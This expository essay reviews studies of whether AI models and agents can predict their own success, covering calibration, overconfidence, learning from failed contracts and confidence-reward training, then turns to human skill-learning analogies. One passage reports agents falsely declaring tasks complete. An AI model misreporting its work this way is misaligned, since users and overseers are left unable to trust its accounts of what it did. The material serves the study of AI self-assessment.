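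A model can be well calibrated about its own success without being able to distinguish the tasks it will complete from the ones it will fail. For example, a model that succeeds on 35% of tasks and predicts a 35% chance of success for every task is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions are no help in choosing between tasks.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from three families to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. All of the models were overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from the ones they would fail. More capable models tended to predict better only in the Claude family.

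Longer tasks are harder to predict. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 software repairs that required changes to several files. Before each repair, a separate copy of the same model read the code, without being able to run or change it, and estimated the chance of success. The last two columns below give the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower scores are better. We can compare each model's score with the score it would have received by stating its true success rate every time.

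| Model | Average prediction | Actual success | Discrimination | Brier score | Brier score from stating the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

All three would have forecast better by ignoring the task and repeating their average. With only 100 tasks, the discrimination figures are uncertain, and even the best is statistically compatible with guessing. Looking at the finished repair did not clearly help. Discrimination was slightly lower then than before the work began, perhaps because a plausible repair is reassuring even when it is wrong.

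*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested three models, two of them small enough to run on a personal computer, on two sets of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. GLM-5.2, the largest, overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points, and the two small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. The two models were like Hedden's twin hikers in the case where both are confident but only one is strong enough to cross.

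### Does failure correct overconfidence?

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models learn from failure. They offered each model a series of nine programming contracts. The model could decline a contract or accept it, gaining a dollar if it succeeded and losing a dollar if it failed. It was able to do half the tasks. They showed the model the results of the contracts it had accepted and told it that an earlier failure was a sign of overconfidence.

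After eight contracts, every model still predicted success more than half the time, but some had changed their behaviour considerably. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of those offered, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and made almost nothing. The models that improved mainly accepted fewer contracts, and became only slightly better at telling which ones they could do.

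A model can earn more just by becoming more cautious. Suppose it gives every task it can do a 0.9 chance of success and every task it can't do a 0.7 chance. Its estimates separate the two kinds of task perfectly, but it accepts everything and on average earns nothing. If experience lowers all its estimates by 0.25, they become 0.65 and 0.45. The model now accepts only the tasks it can do and earns 50 cents per contract offered, though it ranks tasks exactly as before. Barkan and colleagues found that the problem was in the models' estimates, since their decisions were roughly consistent with maximising expected utility given those estimates.

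Experience during a single task was less useful. In another experiment by Barkan and colleagues, ten models estimated their chances of success after every step of a long software repair. Only GPT-4o, the weakest, became much less overconfident as it went along, while all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident.

Training on outcomes seems to work better than showing a model a few failures. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model that performs household tasks in a text-based simulation. At each step the model stated its confidence c that it would complete the task, and part of its reward was

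1 − (c − Y)²

where Y is 1 if it eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. This reward favours honesty. If the true chance is 0.3, stating 0.3 earns 0.79 on average and stating 0.9 earns 0.43. After training, the average gap between stated confidence and observed success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12.

The model had mostly learned which tasks it tended to fail. It was much less able to distinguish good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Hathidara also trained the model on recorded attempts in three environments, and its confidence there became a much better guide to success. But in two of the three, a formula using only the number of steps taken and the length of the model's output predicted success at least as well. Some of what looks like self-knowledge may therefore be knowledge of how far along a task is.

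An agent can only learn from failures that it recognises or that someone reports to it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) finds that agents often declare a task complete when it isn't. On one set of tasks with personal apps, these false reports made up 75.8% of failures among agents that explicitly signal completion. Keeping its own record of successes would make such an agent more overconfident.

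### Forecasting a skill one does not yet have

Practice can make it harder for a learner to know what she is able to do, because her ability keeps changing while she estimates it. She may also misjudge what she is doing. *Cognitive control, intentions, and problem solving in skill learning* (Christensen and Bicknell, 2022) describes how Christensen learned mountain-bike techniques from Bicknell, an experienced rider. He understood one technique in the abstract and thought he was using it, but Bicknell saw that he wasn't and corrected him. This is a single case in which the researchers studied themselves, but it shows a kind of error that more practice alone might not have revealed.

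People's sense of their own movements is also an imprecise guide to their ability. *Sensorimotor confidence during explicit motor adaptation* reports that when 16 people reached for a fixed target, their direction varied with a standard deviation of about 3 degrees, while their sense of where the hand had gone was uncertain by about 5 degrees. Someone who judged her accuracy only from these raw sensations would perceive a scatter of about 6 degrees, twice the real one. A darts player can check her accuracy by looking at the board, but a pianist may find it harder to check her playing, because in the middle of a piece she may hear less of it than a listener does.

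An agent can know its present ability without knowing how much that ability will grow. Suppose the pianist's chance of playing the hard piece well rises from 0.2 to 0.3 in the first month. If it keeps rising by 0.1 a month, it will be 0.7 after five months, and she should carry on. If each month's gain is half the previous month's, it will be only 0.39, and she should switch. Her progress so far fits both patterns. Robots that extrapolate their competence from recent practice face the same ambiguity.

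She may not even know that she has improved. If she plays the piece 20 times at the start and 20 times a month later, the difference between the two success rates has a standard deviation of about 0.14 from chance alone, more than the 0.1 gain she is looking for.

People can underestimate or overestimate how much they will learn. *A Stability Bias in Human Memory* (Nate Kornell and Robert Bjork, 2009) reports that people expected further study to help them remember only a few more word pairs, but it helped a great deal. *Easier Seen Than Done* (Michael Kardas and Ed O'Brien, 2018) reports that watching someone perform a skill many times made people more confident that they could do it, but no better at it. These experiments were short and involved simple skills, so they don't show which way a musician would err over five months. A beginner who has watched many recitals might overestimate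 how much she will learn before she starts, then underestimate it after her first bad week.

Choosing between several forecasts adds its own bias. Suppose the pianist is considering two hard pieces, and her true chance of success with each after practice is 0.5. Her estimate for each is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, so she is right on average. If she picks the piece with the higher estimate, it will be 0.6 three times in four, and 0.55 on average. She will tend to be disappointed even though neither forecast was biased. The disappointment is larger when she compares more pieces or knows less about each.

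Small changes in conditions can also make a forecast based on good records inaccurate, as a delay of a fifth of a second did for Omidi's robot arm. Moving from a practice room to a recital hall is a bigger change, so a musician's record in practice may not predict how well they will play in a recital.

The pianist can start practising and review her decision halfway, instead of relying on a long-range forecast at the start. With the earlier figures, the review helps if it identifies her learning speed correctly 90% of the time, but not if it does so only 80% of the time. Suppose that by then a fast learner gets through the piece 50% of the time and a slow learner 30% of the time. To tell which she is with 90% reliability, she would need to attempt it about 40 times under recital-like conditions, which she is unlikely to manage in March. A teacher who has heard many pupils at the same stage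 may need far fewer performances, because the teacher can also hear why an attempt failed.
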